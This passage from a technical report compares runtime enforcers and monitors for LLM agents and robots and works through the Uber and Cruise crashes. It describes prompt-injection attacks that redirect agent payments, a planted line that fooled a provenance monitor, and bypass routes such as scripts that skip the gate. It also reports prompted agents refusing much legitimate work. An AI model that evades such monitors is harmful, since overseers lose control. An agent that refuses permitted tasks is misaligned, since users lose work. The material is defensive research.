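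For duties without a deadline, such as sending a confirmation after each refund, ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still does not carry them out.

#### Tests on customer service

SOPBench is a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven domains, including a bank, a hotel and a library. Each task comes with written procedures, and some include a request that the procedures forbid. The researchers ran 40 tasks per domain with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks in which the forbidden action did not go through.

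| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Putting the constraints in the prompt made the agent refuse much legitimate work, especially when there were many constraints. Its success rate fell to 18% on tasks with ten or more. With a weaker model, prompting scored only 45% on safety, while ContrAgent stayed at 98%. However, ContrAgent's success rate fell from 90% to 68%, because a gate does not improve a weak model's ability to do the tasks.

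SOPBench states its procedures in a structured form, from which the researchers compiled the contracts. The benchmark is therefore a good test of enforcement, but it makes writing the rules easy. The contracts were also incomplete, despite the 98% safety result. In a replay of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from many models, they detected about 75%, and the researchers attribute the misses to rules that the contracts did not cover.

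Counting violations can also mislead if some rules matter more than others. On another customer-service benchmark, there were no tasks that Claude 3.7 completed in all four attempts without breaking a rule. Nearly every successful run broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of such tasks rose to between 19% and 59%, depending on the domain.

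#### Tests against hidden instructions

The attacks in AgentDojo are prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that the agent's tools return, such as an e-mail or a calendar entry. ContrAgent's contracts treat a recipient or other target as untrusted if it first appears in text returned by a tool and the user has not named it. The gate blocks any call that would act on an untrusted target, unless the target is in the task's set of legitimate targets. Across 22 language models, this reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%.

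The researchers replayed recorded runs up to the first blocked call, then counted the attack as stopped and the user's task as failed, so the result doesn't show how a live agent would have reacted to the block. They also took the legitimate targets from the benchmark's reference solutions and default data. A company would have no reference solutions for new requests, so its gate would probably block more legitimate calls or let more attacks through. A version with contracts learned from the recorded attacks reduced the attacks' success rate to 1.7%, but the researchers tested it on the same attacks and call this result a diagnostic.

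Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only distracted the agent from its task, and others aimed to change the text of its answer. The remaining 18% led the agent to make a harmful call with arguments that were legitimate in themselves.

Two of the paper's three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, which publishes the open-source software that ContrAgent was developed from. The paper describes its limitations in detail, which makes its results more credible, but a company that plans to rely on those results should look for an independent live test.

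### Checking a call while the model writes it

Agent-C, the enforcer in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, intervenes before the model delivers a finished tool call. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each chosen according to probabilities. If the model's weights are public, Agent-C can discard the tokens of a call that breaks the rules and have the model generate another from the same point. Commercial providers do not expose all the probabilities, so with their models Agent-C discards the output and prompts the model again. After a fixed number of failures, it adds an error message to the conversation.

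Its rules can combine the history with data from the company's systems. For example, the agent may read an order only if it has already successfully looked up a customer by e-mail address and that customer owns the order. The tools' developers supply small functions that read an order's owner from the database.

For each proposed call, Agent-C uses a solver to test whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy all the rules together. This detects some calls that break no rule themselves but make a later violation unavoidable. For example, one rule might require an e-mail to the customer after every refund, while another forbids e-mails to customer 17. A refund to customer 17 breaks neither rule immediately, but no continuation can satisfy both, so Agent-C rejects the refund. ContrAgent checks each contract separately, so it would allow the refund and later block the e-mail, leaving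 the agent unable to satisfy the first rule.

The paper proves that an accepted call keeps a compliant trace compliant, assuming that no other process changes the tools' data between the check and the call. If a supervisor withdraws approval for a payment during that interval, Agent-C will have allowed the payment based on outdated information. For a duty such as "close every file you open", a trace counts as compliant as long as the agent can still perform the duty. If the agent tries to finish without doing so, Agent-C can end the session with an error, but it cannot guarantee that the file gets closed.

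One test shows why a prompt is a weak safeguard. A customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account, although the policy in the prompt allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still attempted the PayPal refund. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

### Verifying a plan before the first call

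When a gate blocks a bad call, the agent still has to work out how to finish its task. Dantas and colleagues call the resulting loss the "verifier tax". In one study they reviewed, a gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. ContrAgent's results on SOPBench show that the loss can be smaller if the agent can recover from a block.

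*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses recovery by having the model write a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a graph whose steps are tool calls and whose branches depend on their results. The paper's example is an airline agent that cancels a reservation. The policy allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking and only if the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip. A draft plan looks up the reservation, calculates its age and cancels it if it is recent enough, but does not check for flights already taken.

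A program translates the plan and the rules into Dafny and checks that

- every call satisfies the tool's preconditions,
- the plan cannot get stuck halfway,
- every path through the plan obeys the policy.

The draft fails the last check, so the model receives the error and tries again. Because the proof covers all paths, it also handles later duties, such as reading a file back after writing it. A plan fails if it omits the duty on any successful path.

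The model can still depart from a verified plan, and some plans never pass every check, so Soteria also checks each call at run time. When it blocks a call, the agent can consult the remaining steps of the plan to work out how to continue.

The table compares agents without enforcement to the same agents with Agent-C or Soteria. "Conformance" measures compliance with the policy, and "success" counts tasks completed without breaking it.

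| System and model | Benchmark | Conformance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail and airline service | 77.4% to 100% | 71.8% to 75.2% |
| Agent-C, GPT-5 | Retail and airline service | 83.7% to 100% | 66.1% to 70.6% |
| Soteria, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Airline service | 58.0% to 100% | 30.0% to 70.0% |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 | Airline service | 82.0% to 100% | 52.0% to 88.0% |
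| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 | Retail service | 87.7% to 100% | 46.5% to 90.4% |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 | Long tasks with files and documents | 55.8% to 100% | 11.6% to 18.6% |

The two systems were tested on different versions of the service benchmarks and with different models, so the table does not show which is better. Both teams also reported higher conformance for their own system than for AgentSpec, but each team wrote the AgentSpec rules itself.

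He and colleagues measure conformance by counting violations of the same formulas that Soteria enforces, so a working gate has to score 100%. The score does not show whether the formulas express the airline's policy correctly. The researchers spent a few hours per benchmark writing and checking 24 to 41 formulas, and while auditing the results they corrected some and added others that were missing.

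The improvement in success is better evidence, because it depends on whether the agent finished its work. However, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the long tasks without enforcement if violations are ignored, but only 18.6% with Soteria. Planning raised the model's cost per airline task from $0.32 to $0.80, because Soteria made a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On the long tasks, which needed only one plan, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

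In an experiment with the smaller model GPT-5.4-mini, 74% of the airline tasks were free of violations when the plans were unverified. Verifying the plans raised this to 80%, and adding the run-time gate raised it to 100%. The gate is the better choice for a team that can build only one of the two, since the proof applies only while the model follows the plan.

### When the log lacks the history a rule needs

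All these systems assume that the trace contains the facts their rules refer to. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* by replaying recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC through MonPoly, an existing monitor for first-order temporal logic with time limits. STAC is a collection of 483 attacks that combine individually harmless calls into a harmful sequence.

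Five general rules required approval before any action that deleted things, switched off protection, made a payment, sent data out or controlled a device. The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3% of AgentDojo's harmless runs, which is far too many to use the rules for blocking actions. In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs, because those tasks routinely involve paying bills.

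Most of this imprecision comes from the recordings. AgentDojo gives the agent one request and no further user input, so the user can never approve an action. A rule that requires approval before payment therefore flags every payment, just as a list of risky tools would. In τ-bench, whose policy requires agents to ask before they change a customer's data, Kekatos and colleagues found that the user gave permission before such a change in 52.5% of the 1,980 recorded runs. In the STAC attacks, the user gave permission before the harmful step in 0.6% of cases.

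ContrAgent stopped a similar share of AgentDojo attacks, about 71%, with very few false positives. The measures are not identical, but much of the difference in false positives is probably because ContrAgent had a list of legitimate targets, which the general rules lacked.

#### Where a payee's account number came from

Information about where data came from made the rules more precise. For example, a banking agent might read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money in both a harmless run and an attack. The payee's account number appears in the transaction history in the harmless run, but only in the text of an e-mail in the attack. The final calls look alike, but a rule can distinguish the runs by flagging payments to accounts that have never appeared as a sender or recipient in account data.

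| Rule for banking payments | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Flag payments to unknown payees | 70.0% | 24.0% |

An attacker can exploit this rule. The researchers planted one line in the text the agent reads, formatted like an account directory entry for the attacker's account. The monitor then treated the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. In similar tests with e-mail recipients, the figure was 99%. The planted line affected only the monitor, not the language model.

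The remedy is to trust a payee only if the name or number was returned by a lookup the agent actually made. With this change, the planted line failed in every run, and the rates in the table stayed the same. The weak and strong versions of the rule give identical results on recordings without this attack, so a team has to attack its own monitor to find the difference.

The stronger rule still accepts whatever the lookup returns. Kekatos and colleagues note that it fails if an attacker controls the tool or can forge a matching lookup. An attacker who had once sent the customer a cent might also pass the check, because the genuine transaction history would list the attacker as a sender.

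#### What to record for each call

None of the recordings contained clock times, so rules such as "export data only within 24 hours of consent" could not be tested on them. On logs that the researchers wrote themselves, MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. They propose recording 12 fields for every event:

| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| Who acted, when and in which session | Timestamp, actor, session ID |
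| What the agent did | Tool, action, object, recipient |
| Where the data came from and whether to trust it | Source, trust domain |
| Whether somebody approved it | Approval ID |
| What changed | State before, state after |

The agent framework can easily record these fields at the time of the call, but a team may be unable to reconstruct them later. An approval ID is useful only if the agent's workflow has a step where someone can approve or refuse. For the refund agent, the ID should point to a record in the approval system, never to a customer's message.

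### Exact and semantic predicates

A program can determine exactly whether an amount exceeds $42 or an approval exists for order 17, and the same trace always produces the same verdict. ContrAgent needed only 0.16 milliseconds per call on AgentDojo. But an exact check can still be wrong. For example, a test for the deletion command "rm" misses a Python program that deletes the same files with a different function.

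Rules that depend on meaning, such as a ban on giving dangerous advice, need a judge that can make mistakes. This brings the trade-off described earlier between missed violations and false blocks. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a published classifier reduced the attack success rate from 47.7% to 7.95%, but the agent completed only 41.9% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 72.6% without a defence. ContrAgent's exact tests let 11.1% of attacks succeed but preserved 71.8% of the ordinary tasks in replay.

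It is uncertain how much harm exact tests can cover. The five general rules of Kekatos and colleagues flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records in R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records. They explain that most of the unsafe cases concern the content of text. ContrAgent found 87.0% of the unsafe records, but its contracts were based on the benchmark's own list of risks. A team writing rules for a new agent has no such list, so it should not expect a result close to 87.0%.

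Teams can often change how work is done so that an exact test replaces a judgement about meaning. If supervisors approve orders in a form, the system can check whether order 17 was approved without having to interpret whether an e-mail amounts to approval. Similarly, an agent that may write only to the address in the customer's record cannot send private data to a stranger, whatever the e-mail contains.

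For the remaining cases, a semantic judge should be able to block a call or send it to a person for review, but never approve a call that an exact rule forbids. An attacker who deceives the judge still cannot exceed the refund limit. Sending doubtful cases to a person works only if there are few of them. If the refund agent writes 1,000 harmless e-mails a day and the judge wrongly flags 5%, someone has to review 50 e-mails a day.

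## Testing the monitored system and the assumptions it rests on

The safety argument for a Simplex switch depends on assumptions that also apply, in a broader form, to filters, shields and gates. A team can test most of these assumptions.

### The assumptions and their tests

| Assumption | How its failure shows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The constraint is complete | Someone gets hurt, or nearly does, while every monitor reports compliance | Compare accident and near-miss reports with the monitor's log |
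| The sensed state is true | The monitor's distance differs from an independent measurement | Track the robot and people with separate equipment, in good and bad light |
| The model fits | The robot moves differently from the prediction | Compare each predicted state with the next measured one |
| The response comes in time | The brakes take hold more than 0.3 s after the gap reaches the threshold | Load the processor and the network, and record the longest delay |
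| The backup is available and safe | The robot does not stop, or stops in a dangerous place | Trigger the stop at random moments, with a full load and in every operating mode |
| Every action passes the enforcer | The motors or the payment service carry out commands that the enforcer never logged | Compare the two logs, and try to send commands by other routes |
| The monitor and the system do not fail together | One fault disables both | Disconnect each shared sensor, clock and power supply in turn |

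No test can confirm that the constraint covers every hazard. A robot can keep 0.5 m away from everyone and still drop a box on a worker's foot, and a monitor for the distance rule will not detect it. People who took no part in the hazard analysis should therefore choose some of the test scenarios.

To check whether every action goes through the enforcer, a team needs records that the enforcer did not produce. Suppose the payment service's monthly statement lists 1,204 refunds, but the enforcer's log lists only 1,201. Three refunds bypassed the enforcer, and the team has to find out how, even if all three were legitimate.

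Shared failures can undo much of the benefit of a second sensor. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss one person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same person about once in a million times. If 5% of each sensor's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as dust in the air, they both miss the same person about once in 20,000 times, or 50 times as often. An ordinary test with 10,000 people would probably not reveal the difference, because even the higher rate produces an average of only 0.5 joint misses. The team has to create the shared conditions deliberately, for example by blowing dust across both sensors.

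### Checking reality against a proved model

The *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that a safety proof covers the real machine only to the extent that its model is adequate. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for deriving a run-time check of the model from the proved model.

Their example is a water tank. A controller chooses a flow f of at most 1 litre per second into or out of the tank, and the level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. The controller makes a new decision after at most ε seconds. The model allows any flow for which

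−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

because such a flow cannot overfill the tank before the next decision. A theorem prover confirms that the level then always stays within its limits.

The run-time check uses the previous level x, the new level x⁺, the chosen flow f and the elapsed time t:

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f·t, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

If all these conditions hold, the model could have produced the observed step. If they hold at every step, the model allows the whole run, so the proof covers it.

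ModelPlex starts from the logical statement that at least one run of the model leads from the old state to the new one. Evaluating this statement directly would require solving differential equations during operation, so the theorem prover derives simple arithmetic conditions from it in advance. Mitsch and Platzer point out that these conditions are easy to get wrong when written by hand. For example, the model resets its clock to zero at each decision, so a programmer might require t = 0, but the clock has already advanced when the monitor reads it.

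The method produces three kinds of monitor. In the examples below, the tank holds at most 100 litres and contains 99, and the controller decides every 2 s.

| Monitor | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | The proposed command with the commands the model allows | It rejects 0.8 litres per second, because the limit is (100 − 99)/2 = 0.5, and substitutes a flow proved safe |
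| Model monitor | The last two measured states with the model | At 0.2 litres per second the level should reach 99.4, so a reading of 99.8 suggests another inflow or a faulty sensor |
| Prediction monitor | The worst possible next state with the safety limit | If the real flow may exceed the command by 0.1 litres per second, it permits at most 0.4 |

The model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened. The tank is still safe at that moment if the prediction monitor approved the previous command and the deviation stayed within the stated bound. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no guarantee is possible if reality can differ from the model without limit. The bound of 0.1 litres per second is therefore another assumption that a team has to support with measurements.

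Measurement errors also make an exact comparison impractical. Suppose the warehouse robot brakes from 2 m/s and its speed readings can be off by 0.05 m/s either way. After 0.1 s, its speed should be 1.9 m/s, or 1.95 m/s if dust has halved the deceleration, which is too small a difference to detect reliably. After 0.5 s, the speeds are 1.5 and 1.75 m/s and the difference is clear, but the robot is already partway through a stop that will take too long. The team should therefore test the brakes at the start of each shift, when a long stop does no harm.

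*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) later extended ModelPlex to systems whose sensors reveal only part of their state. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) also extended ModelPlex, carrying the proof through to executable code and leaving the accuracy of the physical model as the condition to check at run time.

### Safety margins for uncertain perception

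A speed sensor usually comes with a known maximum error, but a neural network that estimates distances from camera images does not. It may be accurate to 10 cm for most people and wrong by a metre for someone who is crouching. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns errors on past examples into a margin with a stated probability of being large enough. For the robot's camera, it works as follows:

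1. Collect n encounters with people that the network did not see in training, and measure the true distances with other equipment.
2. For each encounter, record the largest amount by which the network overestimated the distance.
3. Sort these errors and take the k-th smallest as the margin q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the accepted probability of error.
4. During operation, subtract q from every estimate.

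The coverage statement is then

P(true distance ≥ estimate − q throughout the encounter) ≥ 1 − α

If the new encounter comes from the same source as the old ones and their order does not matter, its error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list. It is therefore among the k smallest with a probability of at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This holds for any distribution of errors and any kind of network.

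Suppose the team records 99 encounters and accepts an error probability of 5%. Then k = 95, and the 95th smallest error might be 0.40 m. At 2 m/s, the robot must start responding to a standing person at an estimated distance of 3.5 m instead of 3.1 m.

The 95% is an average in two respects. A different set of 99 encounters would give a different margin, and the true coverage typically varies by about two percentage points between sets. Coverage can also differ between groups of people. If someone is crouching in 10% of encounters, the margin could cover only 60% of those encounters and 99% of the rest, and overall coverage would still be about 95%.

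High coverage requires many examples. The method needs at least 19 for α = 5%, the same minimum as Ray's classifiers for software agents, and at least 999 for α = 0.1%.

The guarantee no longer holds if conditions change between calibration and use, which is called distribution shift. The next table shows how much coverage the 0.40 m margin could lose, assuming the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero during calibration.

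| Conditions | Encounters that the margin covers |
|---|---|
| The same as during calibration | 95% |
| Dim light doubles the spread of the errors | 79% |
| A displaced camera adds 0.2 m to every estimate | 79% |
| Both | 66% |

The monitor cannot detect this from the camera's estimates alone. If the robot also has a laser scanner, the team can count how often the scanner measures a distance below the camera's lower bound. This should happen in about five of 100 encounters, so 21 would be a clear sign that the team must recalibrate or slow the robot down. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the contracts between perception and reasoning components include conformal bounds that vary with the system's state, so that a larger margin could apply in dim aisles. No margin helps when the network fails to detect a person at all, because there is no estimate to correct.

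### Comparing failure rates with the safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It often relies on failure rates from handbooks or suppliers. In *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, Jaradat and Punnekkat propose comparing these rates with the failures that occur in service.

Jaradat and Punnekkat use the example of a fleet of automated guided vehicles, which move materials through a factory where people also work. The hazard is that a moving vehicle loses its ability to detect obstacles. A fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that can cause a hazard, shows that this happens if the control system fails or if both of the vehicle's laser scanners fail. They use the tree to calculate how much less reliable each component could be before the hazard became too likely.

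| Component | Assumed dangerous failures per hour | Limit in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Control system | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.41 × 10⁻¹² |
| Each laser scanner | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.63 × 10⁻⁶ |

During operation, a program divides the number of dangerous failures of a component type by the total running time of all components of that type. If the resulting rate reaches the contract's limit, the contract is broken, and engineers can follow its references to the parts of the fault tree and safety case that they need to revise. The program also calculates upper confidence bounds on the failure rate. After T hours without a failure, the 90% bound is 2.3/T per hour.

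This can work for the scanners. If 100 vehicles run around the clock, their 200 scanners log 1.75 million hours in a year. A year without failures supports a rate below 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour with 90% confidence, which is within the contract, while three failures would break it. For the control system, a year without failures supports only a rate below 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 770,000 times the limit. No realistic amount of operating experience could confirm that the control system meets its contract, although a single failure would break it.

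The limits are also stricter than intended, because Jaradat and Punnekkat compare a hazard probability over a whole year (7.36 × 10⁻⁸ over 8,760 hours) with a permitted 10⁻⁷ per hour. Even if they corrected this, the fleet would need about 26 years without a failure to support a control-system rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. They worked through the example on paper and report no data from real vehicles. Their method also relies on engineers to enter every shared cause in the fault tree, and the example omits shared causes such as dust on both scanners.

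### The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the following sequence comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

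| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | The system classifies her as a bicycle that is not moving |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | It predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second |
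| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | It sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road.

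Uber had added the one-second suppression because false alarms might cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second, the system was supposed to verify the hazard while the operator took over, but it did not alert her. Afterwards, it was designed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not to make an impact less severe.

At 1.2 s, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact. Braking then at the system's limit of 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to below 20 mph if the brakes had reached full force instantly. But the system also limited how quickly its braking could increase. Within that limit, full braking took 1.4 s to develop, and the car would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph.

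The Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber's installation disabled it whenever the experimental system was in control. The two companies were concerned that the systems' radars might interfere with each other, and the brake module could not prioritise between two sources of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. In 17, its system avoided the collision, and in the other three it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

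The main failed assumption was that a backup was available. With the Volvo's braking disabled and its own braking suppressed, Uber's system relied on the operator, who had been looking down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. A camera in the car recorded her gaze, so the data to test this assumption existed. The assumptions about the sensed state and the response time also failed, since the system misclassified the pedestrian and then waited for one of the last 1.2 seconds.

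Uber later changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions and to brake hard even when braking cannot prevent an impact. It also made the Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own estimate for a crash it had already studied, so it does not show how the software would handle a different crash.

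### The Cruise crash in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody on board. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) uses two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 s after the impact. At 1.83 s it started to move again, and it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

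The second movement was a deliberate safety response. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), which the company filed with the US road-safety regulator, explains that a collision detection subsystem chose between staying in place and pulling over out of traffic, depending on the type of collision. The subsystem wrongly classified this one as a side impact, so the car pulled over. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the system did not detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and had the wrong position for the car.

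The backup response was unsafe because it rested on the false assumption that the sensed state was true. Pulling over is reasonable after a scraped door but terrible when a person is under the car. The industry calls such a stable, stopped state a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that the risk is not guaranteed to be minimal.

A latched stop, which only a person could release, would have made the wrong classification harmless. Remote staff connected to the car's video and audio within five seconds, but by then it was already moving. The drawback of latching is that a stationary robotaxi blocks traffic, and Cruise's cars had already caused congestion and obstructed emergency crews. Cruise issued a software update for 950 vehicles and stated that the car would have remained stationary with the update.

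The car finally stopped because its wheels were slipping, which it treated as a problem with its ability to move accurately. Without this check, it might have dragged the woman up to 100 feet. Like a ModelPlex monitor, the check detected that the car was not moving as expected, although it did not identify a trapped person.

### An acceptance test

Neither investigation identified a broken component. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and Koopman reports that Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the Cruise car. A test that only disconnects cables and stops programs would therefore probably have missed both problems. Fault injection, the deliberate introduction of faults, should also include situations that the system is likely to misunderstand. For the warehouse robot, a team could start with these:

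| What the testers do | Result required to pass |
|---|---|
| Make the range finder repeat its last reading | The robot stops because it has no fresh data |
| Delay every scanner message by 0.2 s | The robot detects the delay and stops |
| Spread dust that halves the braking force | The robot lowers its speed limit after the first measured stop |
| Stop the monitor program at full speed | The motors stop the robot when commands cease |
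| Send a drive command from another program | The motors ignore it |
| Push a dummy against the side of the robot, then under its front | The robot stays still until a person releases it |
| Distract the human supervisor during an alarm | The robot stays safe without a reply |

For the refund agent, testers could withdraw an approval between the check and the payment, make the approval service time out, or have the agent run a script that contacts the payment service directly.

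The team then needs four measurements from ordinary operation and staged encounters. This table shows how to record each one, using invented results.

| Measurement | How to count it | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Interventions after which a simulation without the enforcer still keeps 0.5 m | 6 in 40 hours |
| Missed violations | Gaps below 0.5 m that separate tracking equipment detects and the monitor does not report | 0 in 300 staged encounters |
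| Response time | Time from reaching the threshold to the brakes taking hold | Longest of 300: 0.27 s |
| Task success | Deliveries completed without a violation, with and without the enforcer | 186 and 171 of 200 |

Six false alarms in 40 hours is 0.15 per hour. At that rate, 50 robots that each work 16 hours a day would have 120 unnecessary interventions a day. With only six events, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.06 to 0.33 per hour.

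The team cannot count missed violations from the monitor's own log, so it needs tracking equipment that does not share the robot's sensors. It should separately list violations that the monitor reported but the enforcer failed to prevent, because these point to a fault in the response. An average response time is of little use because the braking formula depends on the longest delay. At 2 m/s, the robot travels another 10 cm for every extra 0.05 s.

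To measure the enforcer's effect on task success, the team should run the system live on the same tasks with and without it. On the robot, the runs without an enforcer should use dummies or a simulator. How the team counts success can reverse the result. Suppose the refund agent completes 180 of 200 tasks without a gate but breaks a rule in 30 of them, and completes 165 with a gate without breaking any rules. If the team counts all completed tasks, the gate lowers success from 90% to 82.5%. If it counts only those completed within the rules, the gate raises success from 75% to 82.5%.

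### How little a clean record supports

The monitor missed no violations in 300 staged encounters. If each encounter has an independent probability p of a missed violation, the chance of n encounters without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300, the chances are as follows:

| True failure rate | Chance of 300 clean encounters |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 300 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% |

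A robot that fails once in 300 encounters would therefore pass this test more than a third of the time. To find the highest failure rate that the result supports with 95% confidence, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05. The solution is close to 3/n:

| Encounters without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

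If each of the 50 robots meets people 200 times a day, a limit of 1% would allow 100 failures in 10,000 encounters every day. The longest response time has the same weakness, because even if 300 stops all took no more than 0.3 s, one stop in 100 could still take longer.

These limits also assume that the test encounters resemble those in service. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and none of its 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated driving involved hitting a pedestrian. By the same formula, 50,000 trips without hitting a pedestrian support a collision rate below about one in 17,000 trips. But on most of those trips, probably nobody was crossing the road in the dark away from a crosswalk, so the record contained very little evidence about how the system would handle that situation.

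If a run fails, the team should include it in the results. One failure in 300 runs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. If the team then fixes the fault, it has to repeat the test on the version it will use, because the changed software may contain new errors.

A team can learn more from the same 300 encounters by recording how close each one came to a violation. If the smallest gap was 0.9 m, the robot probably has some reserve, while a smallest gap of 0.51 m suggests that a slightly slipperier floor would have caused a failure. Staging difficult encounters also gives more information than long hours in empty aisles, as long as the team does not present the resulting failure rate as the rate in ordinary operation. In service, the fleet would have 300,000 encounters a month, but these tighten the limit only if separate equipment still checks for violations that the monitors miss.
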